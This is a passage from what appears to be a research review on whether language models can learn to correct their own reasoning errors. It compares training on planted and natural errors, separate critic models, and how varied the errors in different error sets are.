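Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, must closely match the model's own errors or provide much richer information. Testing this would require the same supervised training on the model's own errors, which they did not try, although a program can check every step in both tasks.

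Other studies suggest that supervised training can work. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut a model's failed solutions in half, had the model retry the second half until it reached the right answer, and trained it only on the new endings. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 37.5%, compared with 34.7% after training on the same number of correct solutions. The small advantage may not come from learning to correct errors, because the first half of a failed solution does not always contain an error.

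*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev et al., 2026) found a larger effect on 4×4 Sudoku. Training a model to back out of its own failed attempts raised the share of solved puzzles by 17 to 18 percentage points over training on correct solutions alone. But backing out deletes the failed attempt from the text, so the mistake is no longer in the model's context.

Supervised training can work even with planted errors. Ye and colleagues inserted errors and corrections into the data from which a model first learned to solve word problems. Inserting errors at a rate of 50% raised accuracy on one set of the hardest problems from 78% to 94%. Adding such data later had little effect when they trained only a small set of extra weights, but helped when they retrained the whole model on enough examples. Too little training may therefore have limited Wu and colleagues' results. They report training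 on about 100,000 planted errors, but their published settings imply only about 20,000.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee a benefit from planted errors either. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model to continue from planted mistakes. The model solved 24% of problems that began with a planted mistake, compared with 19% after the same training without such mistakes. On ordinary problems, both versions scored 41%. With 100 problems per test, each score has a standard error of four to five points, so even the improvement on planted mistakes could be due to chance.

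Supervised training itself therefore does not seem to be the problem, though its amount and timing may matter. Poor training alone would not explain why Qwen corrected nearly all planted errors but fewer than half of the natural ones. The most likely explanation is that a model makes errors where its calculations are unreliable, which makes those errors harder for it to correct.

### What this means for a separate critic

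Wu and colleagues studied simple tasks and small models that had to correct themselves. A separate critic might do better, since it need not share the solver's weaknesses. OpenAI's CriticGPT learned mostly from inserted bugs, and raters still preferred its critiques of natural errors to critiques written by humans. Chi and Wang found that their step-checker, trained on planted errors, also helped pick the best of eight solutions to logic problems, which does not require the checker to repair anything.

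A critic built from the same model as the solver may be less useful. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Across 14 models, the rate of successful correction was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. This difference cannot explain the gap Wu and colleagues found, because their planted and natural errors both appeared in the model's own output.

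But most of the errors in Tsui's main test were planted, and none came from the model being tested. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. A test with planted errors could therefore greatly overestimate how much a model gains from reviewing its own work as if it were someone else's.

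### Equal shares, different spread

Two sets of errors of the same type can also differ in how varied they are. *RealMath-Eval*, which collects high-school students' exam answers and models' imitations of them, gives some evidence of this. Mao and colleagues embedded 278 passages where students lost marks and 328 where the models did. The average distance from a passage to its nearest neighbours was 0.176 for the students and 0.114 for the models, which is 35% lower. The steps in the models' errors were also easier for other language models to predict.

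Nobody planted the models' errors. Part of the difference comes from which models wrote the solutions. Without the Qwen models, the gap in distance shrinks from 35% to 15%, or to 9% with a different embedding model. Repetition may explain some of the remaining gap, because seven models together wrote 16 solutions to each problem, so some wrote several, while the 16 student answers presumably came from different people.

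Mao and colleagues did not sort the mathematical errors in both sets into the same types, so their result does not show how much of the difference lies within types. To see how much a difference within a type could matter, suppose sign errors make up 20% of both a planted set and a set of student errors. The planted ones all come from removing brackets, but only a quarter of the students' do. The rest come from other mistakes, such as moving a term across an equation or differentiating a cosine. A checker that catches 90% of the bracket errors and 40% of the others will catch 90% of the planted sign errors but only 52.5% of the students'.

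A finer taxonomy would reveal this difference if it had a separate category for bracket errors. Researchers can also look for such differences without naming subtypes in advance, by measuring the distances between errors of the same type within each set. The synthetic and natural sets should then contain the same number of errors from the same problems. Comparing the distances within two separate groups of students would show how much the spread varies naturally.
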